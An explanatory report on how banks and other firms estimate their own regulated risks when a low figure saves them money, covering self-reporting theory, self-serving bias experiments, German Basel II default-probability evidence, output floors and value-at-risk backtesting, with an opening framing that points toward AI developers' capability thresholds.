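# How firms judge their own risk when a low estimate pays, and what this predicts for AI developers

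## Why firms judge their own risk, and how bias in their judgments is detected

In regulation, self-assessment is a firm's own estimate of a risk it creates, which helps determine what a rule or public commitment requires of it. Banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, which helps determine their capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's funding that must be shareholders' money. Drug companies run trials of their own drugs. Factories report their own emissions, aircraft makers analyse the safety of their own designs, and food companies in the United States may declare a new ingredient safe on their own authority. Developers of advanced AI now make a similar judgment when they decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's published framework calls for stronger safeguards.

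A low estimate usually saves the firm money. The bank can lend more against the same shareholders' money, and the factory avoids buying a filter. Firms may therefore under-report, which means stating a risk as lower than the evidence available to them supports, whether on purpose or not. It is hard to test whether they do, because outsiders usually don't know the true risk, which is why they need the firm's estimate.

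### Why regulators ask the firm

Firms hold most of the evidence about their own risk. A bank has years of repayment records for its borrowers, and a drug company knows which patients dropped out of its trial. Firms also often employ the people best able to interpret that evidence. The engineers who designed a flight-control system, for example, understand it better than an inspector who reads about it in a file. A regulator could demand the records and hire its own engineers, but it would have to do this for every firm and start again whenever the products changed.

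*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) formally models how self-reporting saves inspection costs. It compares a regulator who only inspects at random with one who also lets offenders report themselves in return for a smaller, certain payment. Offenders who report themselves need no inspection. If 300 of 1,000 plants break a rule and the regulator inspects a fifth of the plants whose conduct it does not know, honest reports from the 300 cut inspections from 200 to 140. With the right payment, the scheme deters just as many plants as before.

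The offenders they describe, though, report an act, and in the basic model an inspection establishes for certain whether it took place. A risk estimate can't be checked this way. No inspector can look up the true probability that a borrower will default, and two competent analysts may reach different figures from the same records. The firm therefore has discretion in choosing the methods, data, assumptions and readings of the rule that go into the estimate. It has a conflict of interest because it also gains from a low figure.

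### When a low estimate pays

The economic analysis of this choice goes back to *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as quantities that the public chooses, partly through its spending on police and courts. Kaplow and Shavell added the option of confessing. In their model, a person who has done harm can report it and pay a sum r with certainty, or keep quiet and face a probability p of being examined and paying a larger sum s. Someone who cares only about the average outcome reports when r is no greater than p times s.

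For a risk estimate, the certain sum is whatever the firm gives up by stating the risk honestly. Penalties for bad estimates also tend to arrive years later, so the comparison needs a discount for delay, which the basic model leaves out. With that added, the firm gains from under-reporting when

S > p × F / (1 + d)ᵗ

where S is the saving now, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, d the yearly discount rate and t the number of years before the penalty falls due.

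Suppose an honest estimate would cost a firm $10 million this year. The penalty for a false one is $60 million and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected penalty is $12 million and honesty pays. If the penalty comes five years later and the firm discounts at 8% a year, the present value of the expected penalty falls to about $8.2 million and under-reporting pays. To make honesty pay again, the regulator would have to raise the penalty to about $73 million, or the chance of detection to nearly 25%.

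Deterrence also depends on how often examinations find the violations that exist. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, examinations sometimes miss a real violation, and the expected penalty falls in proportion to the misses. Misses could be frequent for risk estimates, because an examiner who suspects that a stated 1% should have been 3% may be unable to prove it. If half of all examinations fail in this way, the penalty in the example has to reach about $147 million. Penalties have a maximum, which Kaplow and Shavell suggest interpreting as the offender's wealth. Once the penalty reaches that maximum, only better detection can increase deterrence.

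The same paper also finds that, when harms come in several grades, the cheapest scheme that keeps every firm honest examines firms reporting no harm most often and never examines those admitting the worst harm. This is because a firm gains the most from a false report when it reports no harm. If admitting the worst grade costs $10 million and the maximum penalty is $60 million, the regulator must examine one in six of the firms that report no harm, but only one in eleven of those that admit to a $5 million violation.

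This analysis treats the firm as a single decision-maker. But the manager who signs the estimate may collect a bonus for it this year and work elsewhere by year five, so a low figure can be in the manager's interest even when it is not in the firm's.

### Five ways to bend an estimate

For example, a factory may have to estimate how much solvent it releases in a year and face a stricter permit above 100 tonnes. It can lower the estimate by choosing a favorable method, such as calculating emissions from standard industry factors when a meter on the chimney would give a higher figure. It can select its data by measuring on days when production is slow. If the true total is 104 tonnes, it can interpret the threshold in its favor, arguing that the rule covers only "process" emissions and excludes the six tonnes that leak from storage tanks. It can omit something it knows and the regulator does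 not, such as a faulty valve. It can also falsify the data by recording readings that nobody took.

These ways of lowering an estimate differ in how easily they can be detected. A falsified reading conflicts with a fact, and a meter log or a former employee can expose it. An omission leaves a trace only if someone else learns of the valve. A convenient method, a lenient sample or a generous reading of the rule may each be defensible on its own, and the firm can publish all its reasoning without an inspector finding a lie in it. In terms of the formula, the chance of detection is lowest where the firm has the most discretion, so a calculating firm would choose favorable methods long before it falsified readings. People who sincerely believe their report could also make the same choices.

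### Bias without intent

Self-serving bias is error, often unintentional, that favors the person judging. The best-known evidence comes from a series of experiments on one legal case. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer reported the most informative experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist David Autor describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

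In a bargaining experiment, two participants play a motorcyclist and the car driver he is suing for $100,000 after a collision. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them. Before negotiating, each estimates what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair and guesses what a judge who read the same papers awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a dollar. The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement costs each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. If they fail to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

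The experimenters randomly varied only whether participants learned their side before reading the file or after reading it and making their guesses. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) recounts an earlier experiment, from 1993, in which a team including Loewenstein found that plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, nearly half the award itself, and that pairs with wider gaps settled less often. But that pattern might have arisen because some people are combative, and both guess high and refuse to settle. Randomizing the order rules out this explanation, since combative people end up in both groups. Pairs who knew their roles before reading still reached agreement less often.

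In *Creating Convergence*, a follow-up on the same case, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) first assigned 98 business students their roles. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, and 65% of pairs settled. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was $4,676 and 96% settled. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponent to show it but thought themselves immune. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information, which is consistent with the success of a task that makes people consider weaknesses they would otherwise neglect.

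Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 design in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success. Their results mainly cast doubt on whether knowing one's role early makes negotiations fail. The tendency to predict in one's own favour, which matters more for risk estimates, has wider support. Stark and Milyavsky found it in 468 law students who acted as counsel rather than as the parties, a role closer to that of an employee estimating a risk for an employer. They also cite an experiment in which offering 100 euros for an accurate forecast did not reduce the bias.

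If that carries over to firms, larger penalties may do little to reduce unintended bias, because people who have it do not think they are under-reporting. Listing weaknesses may not work either. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers who tried it on practising lawyers with real cases could not reproduce the classroom result.

### Telling bias from honest error

Honest estimates are often badly wrong too, but biased estimates tend to be wrong in the direction that benefits the firm. Researchers have five main ways to look for this pattern. None of them shows motive, which requires other evidence, such as internal messages or a second, higher estimate that the firm used for its own decisions.

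#### Later outcomes

The most direct way to detect bias is to compare forecasts with what later happened. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement offer better than the result they got in court. These mistakes cost the plaintiffs $43,100 on average and the defendants $1,140,000. With many forecasts, it becomes possible to see whether the errors consistently run in one direction. But the California figures cover only disputes that failed to settle, where overconfident parties are probably over-represented. Errors can also run in one direction because of shared bad luck, as when a recession makes every bank's forecast look too optimistic.

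Bias is harder to detect in estimates of rare events. If a firm puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and the true chance is 5%, it still has a 36% chance of going twenty years without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about such risks, and a single disaster does not refute a low estimate either.

#### Two judges with different stakes

If two parties judge the same thing and only their interests differ, a gap between their judgments shows that the judgments vary with the stakes, even when nobody knows the truth. The motorcycle case uses this comparison, and economists have made a similar one with German loan data. The 1993 "judge" was an expert whom the researchers asked to value the claim, but that hardly matters when the comparison is between the two sides. The gap does not show which party is wrong, and if both gain from a low figure, they may agree on one that is far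 too low.

Outside the laboratory, the two parties differ in other ways. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards which districts were comparable to their own for setting pay, and concluded that the answers were self-serving. Autor's notes list three objections: the answers may have been bargaining tactics, some unmeasured factor may have driven them, and the study was not an experiment.

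#### Bunching just inside a limit

If the stricter permit starts at 100 tonnes, and many factories report 97 to 100 while hardly any report 100 to 103, the limit has probably influenced the figures. Without it, there would be no reason for them to cluster just below 100. This test needs only the reports, but it needs a large number of them. It cannot distinguish a factory that understated its figure from one that fitted a filter and really did get down to 99 tonnes, which was the purpose of the rule. It also misses firms that under-report by a wide margin, because their figures fall well below the limit.

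#### Independent measurement

In an independent measurement, someone the firm neither chose nor pays measures the same risk. It is the only one of these tests that can measure the error in a single firm's report within weeks. However, it has to cover the same quantity and period as the firm's report, because a visit on one day may catch a plant at its worst. It also works better for emissions than for the chance of a rare accident, where the outsider can only make another judgment, often with less information than the firm has.

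#### Random assignment

Real lawyers' forecasts tend to favour their clients, but lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so that choice, rather than the role, could explain the bias. Spamann (2024) makes this point about the courtroom evidence, and it applies equally to firms that choose their own consultants or method of assessment. Assigning roles at random removes the problem. Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, regard this control over conditions as the main advantage of experiments, since field data seldom show whether a legal change caused a change in behaviour or just coincided with it.

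If people decide differently in different settings, a laboratory finding about students with a few dollars at stake may not hold for a bank's risk department. Randomising the real rules gives stronger evidence, but regulators rarely allow it. Researchers in Gujarat, India, were able to do it with the auditors of industrial plants. Any randomised experiment measures an average effect, so it cannot establish that a particular firm biased a particular estimate.

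## Banks' estimates of loan defaults under Basel II

In 2007 Germany and many other countries began to let large banks calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. German banks made the change one group of loans at a time, so for several years a company could have loans from two banks, only one of which used its estimate for that loan to calculate its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating how likely the same company was to default, and the central bank's records show which companies later defaulted.

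### Risk weights and the 2007 change

Regulators require banks to hold capital because this money, which belongs to shareholders, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks tend to choose less capital than the public would want, since deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift part of the cost of a failure onto others.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, negotiates common standards that its members write into national law. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), gave every asset a risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and needed capital equal to at least 8% of the total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was a profitable utility or a struggling retailer. The retailer would pay more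 interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers.

Basel II's standardized approach kept the 100% risk weight for companies without an external credit rating, which included almost all German companies. Under the alternative, the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) within the next year, and a formula converts the PD into a risk weight. The bank's model typically starts from the company's accounts and may add judgments about its managers or competitors. Loan officers can override the result. A supervisor must approve the model before the bank uses it, but the bank keeps considerable discretion over what goes into it.

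### From probability to capital

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, give the formula for K, the capital that a company loan requires as a share of the loan:

K = LGD × [N(x) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

where x = (N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)

LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse. N(x) is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks should cover ordinary losses from their income and provisions. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, M is the remaining life of the loan in years, and b adjusts for that life. The Basel rules set R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD) and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²,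 so both depend on the PD.

Suppose a bank has an unsecured €10 million loan with 2.5 years to run, the standard LGD of 45% and a PD of 0.38%, the median in the German data. In the one-in-a-thousand year, 8.33% of such borrowers would default. Subtracting the 0.38% expected to default in an average year and multiplying by the LGD gives 3.58% of the loan, which the maturity adjustment raises to 4.89%. Basel II multiplied this by 1.06, so the bank needed capital of 5.19%, or €519,000. If the bank had estimated the PD a quarter lower, at 0.285%, it would have needed 4.49%, or €449,000. The lower estimate frees €70,000, enough to support about €1.55 million of further loans of the same kind.

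Required capital rises steeply with PD for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. On the same loan terms, lowering the PD estimate from 2% to 1% reduces the requirement from 9.7% to 7.8% of the loan, while lowering it from 6% to 5% reduces the requirement only from 13.5% to 12.7%. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by lowering its PD estimates for its safest borrowers. Those borrowers also default least often, so errors in their estimates take longest to show up.

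### The same company at two banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022; working paper 2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change with data from the German credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 adopted the internal ratings-based approach, because the models were expensive to build and run. Those 45 made about half of the loans.

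Each bank adopting the new approach submitted a plan for moving its loan portfolios to it, usually within five years. A portfolio could move only after the bank had used the model internally for at least three years and the supervisor had approved it. Supervisors examined the models roughly in order of application and held back the weaker ones. All the loans in a portfolio moved together and permanently, so a bank could not choose which loans within it to move. The banks also reported PDs for the portfolios still waiting, although those figures did not yet affect capital.

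The main test uses companies that, in the same year, had some loans whose estimated probability of default (PD) determined the bank's capital requirement and others whose PD did not. Under German loan contracts, a company that defaults on one bank loan generally defaults on all of them, so differences in collateral or maturity should not affect the PD. The PD was 29% lower on average where it determined capital, and 22% lower when Behn and colleagues also allowed for each bank's general tendency to estimate high or low in a given year. For a loan at the median PD, they calculate that correcting a gap of this size would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

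This comparison alone cannot show which bank was right, because the two banks had different stakes in their estimates. The bank whose probability of default (PD) estimate did not yet affect its capital also had a stake, because the supervisor used such estimates when deciding whether to approve the model. Some banks may have estimated cautiously while awaiting approval, which would widen the gap.

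The table compares average PDs at the 45 banks with the share of their loans that defaulted over the following year.

| Year | PD where it set capital | Actual defaults | PD where it did not | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

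Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were lower than actual default rates in all five years for loans where the PD set the capital requirement and a low estimate saved capital. For the comparison loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards, so there was some caution in that group.

To estimate the missing capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported PD. In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, about nine times as many. In the riskiest group, the default rate was only 1.2 times the average PD. Using actual default rates instead of PDs would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of this €34.7 billion shortfall.

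That total probably overstates the bias. Sorting loans by reported PD tends to put those whose risk the bank underestimated by chance in the lowest group. Estimates that were imprecise but right on average would therefore also produce a shortfall there, and the steep part of the curve would magnify it. But imprecision alone would make the PDs in the highest group too high, and they were also slightly too low.

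### Where banks had more to gain

If banks were responding to the capital rule, the bias should be larger where a low estimate saved them more. In the first of several tests of this, Behn and colleagues split companies by their average PD across banks at the start of the data, which largely avoids the sorting problem. PDs used to set capital were about 30% lower than other PDs among the safer half of companies and about 12% lower among the riskier half, as expected from the concave curve.

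A bank close to its minimum capital also gains more from a low estimate than one with plenty to spare. Among loans already under the new approach, banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. The banks with the most capital, above 16.7% of risk-weighted assets, overestimated PDs on average. Banks that earned more of their income from lending reported lower PDs than banks with large investment-banking businesses, for which the capital charge on loans mattered less. These tests compare only loans under the new approach, so the order in which portfolios moved to it cannot explain the results.

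The evidence that more discretion produced more bias is thinner. Some banks used a "foundation" version of the new approach, in which they estimated only the PD, while others used an "advanced" version and estimated the LGD too. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses. Yet the bias in PDs was larger under the advanced version only in 2008, and from 2010 it was larger under the foundation version. Banks using the advanced version may have lowered their capital requirements through their LGD estimates, which are harder to check. These comparisons use simple averages, and the differences tended to lose statistical significance when Behn and colleagues added their usual controls. They also found a weaker bias for the very few companies with an external credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate.

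Banks used the capital they saved to lend more. After the reform, those that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

### Old loans, new loans and intent

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the PD of existing borrowers when their loans moved to the new approach, which suggests that banks did not simply lower their figures once the figures began to count. The bias came in with new lending. Among loans under the new approach, banks underestimated defaults more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the old approach showed no such difference.

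This makes it unlikely that banks lowered figures the supervisor had already seen, which would be the crudest kind of under-reporting. They could still have deliberately under-reported on new loans, which had no earlier estimates for comparison, and left existing PDs alone because a sudden fall would have attracted attention. But loan officers could have produced the same pattern without planning to, by giving less weight to discouraging facts that the accounts did not show, such as a quarrel among a company's managers. Behn and colleagues write that they are not alleging outright fraud.

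Behn and colleagues conclude that banks knew of risks that their estimated probabilities of default (PDs) left out. Their best evidence is the interest rates banks charged. Loans whose capital requirement depended on the PD carried an average rate of 8.8%, against 7.9% for other loans. For the same company in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the first kind. Banks would have had no reason to charge a borrower more if they thought it was safer.

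This inference depends on limited data. The credit register contains no interest rates, so the study estimates them from changes in loan balances and each company's total interest payments. The same-company comparison uses only 1,677 observations. It adjusts for loan size and collateral, but the rate also depends on maturity and bargaining power. The interest rates are therefore evidence of deliberate under-reporting, but they don't prove it.

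### Selection, the crisis and honest error

Two facts count against the possibility that banks started with the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. Supervisors approved the models with the best records first, and those models did distinguish slightly better between companies that defaulted and companies that did not. Starting with the optimistic models would also have put the bias in loans that banks already held, but most of the bias was in new loans.

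The financial crisis is a more serious alternative explanation. A model fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in a recession, and this may explain part of the large gap in 2008. It does not explain why the same banks, in the same recession, were about right on the loans whose PDs did not affect capital. The difference between the two groups of loans was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012, after the recession had ended.

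Honest error is harder to rule out, because the rule may have favored errors on the low side. Suppose five banks assess the same company with honest models and estimate its probability of default at 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.7%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the loan, and the credit register records 0.3%. The recorded estimates will then be too low on average, even though no bank deliberately lowered its estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it fits the finding that the bias came in with new loans. It fits the interest rates less well, since an over-optimistic bank should have charged less than its rivals. Behn and colleagues accept that it may have happened alongside under-reporting, and their data don't show how much each contributed.

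Supervisors had approved all these models. They had hundreds to check, reviewed each one separately and could not see the loans' interest rates. Defaults among safe borrowers are also rare. If a bank estimates a 0.1% annual probability of default for each of 500 borrowers and the true figure is 0.5%, there is a 29% chance that at most one of them defaults in a given year. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they pooled the loans of 45 banks over five years.

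### American loan syndicates

In *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar link between capital and risk estimates in the United States. They used syndicated loans, which are large loans shared by several banks, because each bank reports its own probability of default (PD) for the same borrower in the same quarter. An earlier draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the syndicate median and another's were 69% above it.

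Banks with less capital tended to give lower PDs than the other banks in the syndicate. A ratio of Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) to risk-weighted assets that was one percentage point lower went with PDs that were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The relationship also held within individual banks over time, so a bank's estimates were lower relative to the other banks' when its own capital was lower. A fixed, relaxed attitude to risk might lead a bank both to hold little capital and to estimate low, but it cannot explain why the bank's estimates changed with its capital.

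The link was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. It also held for banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which makes it less likely that banks short of capital were just joining the syndicates they felt most optimistic about. PDs at banks short of capital also explained less of the variation in the interest those banks charged, though this result depends on only eight banks. They may have set prices using information that they left out of their reported estimates.

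Plosser and Santos compare banks' estimates with each other, not with later defaults, so they cannot say whether the low estimates were wrong. Unlike in the German results, the gap between banks with more and less capital was larger for risky borrowers than for safe ones. This may be because they measure the gap in percentage points, and a bank that cuts every PD by a quarter takes more points off a risky loan's PD than a safe one's.

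Firestone and Rezende found a much weaker pattern in similar data. They used a Federal Reserve survey from May 2011, in which nine large American banks reported their estimates for 659 syndicated loans. The median probability of default (PD) was 0.36%, yet in more than a tenth of the comparisons, two banks' PDs for the same loan differed by over a percentage point. Most of this disagreement had no consistent direction, but two banks were significantly below the median bank, by 0.62 and 0.33 percentage points, and one was above it by 0.45.

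The differences in loss given default (LGD) were more consistent, and large enough that the bank with the highest estimates would have needed about twice as much capital for the same loans as the bank with the lowest. Firestone and Rezende point out that these differences can be legitimate, because some banks are better at recovering money from borrowers in default. Banks with low estimates of the probability of default (PD) were no more likely to have low LGDs, as they might have been if they were trying to reduce their required capital by lowering both estimates.

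These results do not contradict those of Plosser and Santos, since Firestone and Rezende did not test whether the low estimates came from banks short of capital. Their study was also less likely to detect a bias. Their data cover a single date, and PDs varied so much that a sizable bias at one bank could look like chance. Fewer than 2% of the borrower-bank pairs involved private companies, where Plosser and Santos found the strongest link. None of the nine banks had permission yet to use its estimates for its capital requirement, so a low PD did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold.

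That last point also applies to the American banks in Plosser and Santos's data. Firestone and Rezende report that no American bank had received permission by October 2013, just after those data end, so these banks could only have been preparing for a later saving. Some of the foreign banks already had approval. Consistent with this difference, the link with capital was statistically significant for foreign banks on both of Plosser and Santos's measures, and for American banks on only one.

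### A floor under modelled capital

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit what banks could gain from their models. It raised the minimum probability of default that a bank may use, wrote more detailed rules for estimation and added an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standardized approach.

The standardized requirement for the €10 million loan is €800,000, and 72.5% of that is €580,000. The requirement calculated from the PD of 0.38% was €519,000, and the lower PD reduced it to €449,000. If all the bank's loans were like this one, it would have to hold €580,000 for each with either PD, so the lower estimate would save it nothing. The floor works without anyone having to detect a biased estimate, which supervisors had found difficult. However, it applies to the bank's total requirement, so a bank whose total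 is above the floor still gains from a low PD. Where the floor binds, a loan to a very safe borrower requires as much capital as a loan to a moderately safe one, which brings back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve.

The European Union's 2024 banking law set the floor at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, rising each year to 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own estimate of the company's PD is 0.5% or less. For the example loan, this lowers even the full 72.5% floor to €377,000, below both modelled figures, so the bank's estimate determines the requirement again. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the rules to January 2027.

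American rules are already stricter. The largest banks calculate their capital under both approaches and must meet the more demanding requirement, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. A low PD therefore cannot take them below the standardized figure. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed going further by replacing internal models for credit risk with standardized weights that follow credit quality more closely than the current ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected the rules to become final shortly but gave no date, as reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

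## Banks' forecasts of their own trading losses

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives they trade, and since the late 1990s these estimates have helped determine their capital requirements. Unlike a loan estimate, a trading forecast covers a single day, so the bank knows by the next evening whether its losses exceeded the forecast. Regulators therefore introduced a penalty for banks whose losses exceed their forecasts too often.

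### Value-at-risk and the multiplier

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. If daily results follow a normal distribution around zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. A bank that assumes less volatile markets therefore reports a lower VaR for the same positions.

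The capital rule uses the 99% VaR over ten days, which banks may obtain by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. The requirement is

C = max(VaR yesterday, k × average VaR over the past 60 days)

where k is a multiplier of at least 3. In practice the second term almost always decides.

The multiplier depends on backtesting, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. Every quarter the bank counts its breaches, the days in the past year on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a bank falls in each zone if its VaR covers 99% of days, and if it covers only 97%.

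| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance with 99% coverage | Chance with 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The yellow zone exists because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalizing many good ones. A bank in the yellow zone faces a higher multiplier unless it shows that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is almost automatic. The test often misses smaller errors. A model that covers 98% of days stays in the green zone 44% of the time, even though its VaR is about 12% too low if results are normally distributed.

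### A penalty that mostly restores the honest figure

Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million. If it reports that figure, it must hold $300 million in capital. If it reports $70 million, it holds $210 million, which is $90 million too little. With normally distributed results, it should then have about 13 breaches a year, which would probably put it in the red zone. But even the top multiplier raises its capital only to $280 million, which is still $20 million too little.

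The Basel Committee chose the multiplier steps to bring capital back to roughly where an accurate model would have put it. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that a bank's VaR covers losses on 98% of days, not the intended 99%. Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up the shortfall. By the same arithmetic, the top multiplier of 4 fully corrects a VaR that is a quarter too low, but not one that is even lower. A higher multiplier also doesn't recover what the bank saved before the breaches accumulated.

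A smaller understatement also lowers a bank's required capital, but only slightly. A bank that reports $81 million instead of $100 million has 97% coverage. With the probabilities in the Committee's framework, its multiplier would average about 3.64 and its required capital about $294 million. Bad luck would sometimes raise an honest bank's multiplier, so it would average 3.05 and the bank's required capital $305 million.

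The example leaves out the supervisor's strongest power, which is to withdraw approval of the model and make the bank use a standardized calculation that usually requires more capital. It also leaves out the cost of defending a model to the supervisor and the reaction of investors who read about the breaches in the bank's accounts. These omissions understate the penalties for under-reporting, but the example also overstates them by assuming that supervisors impose every one. The framework states that supervisors should not punish bad luck and that nearly all models may fail to predict an unexpected burst of volatility. A bank that under-reports just before a crisis therefore has a plausible excuse.

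### Fees that hide losses

Banks could also choose how to measure the losses they compared with the forecast. VaR estimates what yesterday's positions could lose, but a trading desk's daily result also includes customers' fees and the profits from trades made during the day. Including steady fee income makes the result less likely to show a loss larger than the VaR. The 1996 framework urged banks to develop tests both with and without these two items, and let national supervisors decide which tests to emphasize.

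Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks for 2005–2008. Fewer than 6% tested their models on results that excluded both fees and trading during the day. Those banks averaged 6.12 breaches of their loss forecasts a year, against 3.18 for the whole sample. The supervisors' test would have rejected 23.5% of models using results without these two items and 10.8% using results with both. Frésard and colleagues roughly estimate that including them could reduce an average bank's capital for trading risk by 17%.

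The extra items do not always help the bank. The Spanish bank La Caixa published both counts. In 2007 it had eight breaches on clean results and three on full results, but in 2008 it had five on clean results and nine on full results, because volatile trading during the day added losses. Many banks may have used full results simply because they already had them. When American regulators proposed in 2006 that banks use clean results, most leading banks agreed that the change made sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

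### Breaches at banks short of capital

The German loan data could show bias because the same company had loans under two sets of rules. For trading, the evidence comes from comparing the same bank at times when it had more and less capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaRs and breaches by hand from the public reports of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks. Their main data cover 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) between 2002 and 2013.

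A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Outside the crisis, their loss forecasts were generally too high. Banks may have wanted to stay well below the yellow zone, and the fees included in their results probably also reduced the number of breaches. These averages don't support the claim that banks always understate trading risk.

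The main test relates breaches in a quarter to the bank's equity (shareholders' money) as a share of its assets at the start of that quarter. A fall of one standard deviation in this ratio preceded 1.17 more breaches, compared with an average of 0.54. That is a large fall, which would take a bank from the median ratio of 5.2% to about 3.2%. Begley and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the extra breaches correspond to a VaR about a fifth too low.

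Banks short of capital may also take bigger risks, but that alone would not produce this result. A riskier portfolio has larger losses, but an honestly estimated VaR is larger too, so losses should still exceed it on one day in a hundred. The number of breaches therefore measures forecast error. The test also controls for each bank's usual number of breaches and for the average across banks in each quarter, so lasting differences in modeling skill and shocks that hit all banks equally cannot explain the result.

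### Bad models and convenient ones

An innocent explanation is still possible, because some banks may have been less prepared for the financial crisis than others. Their models would have failed more often, and the same events would have reduced their equity, even if the banks weren't trying to save capital.

To test this, Begley and colleagues used the line between the green and yellow zones. The fifth breach in a year raises the multiplier by 0.40 and brings closer scrutiny, while each of the next four adds only 0.10 to 0.15. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone therefore has less to lose from another breach and a stronger reason to report a low VaR. But model quality should not change suddenly between a bank with three recent breaches and one with four.

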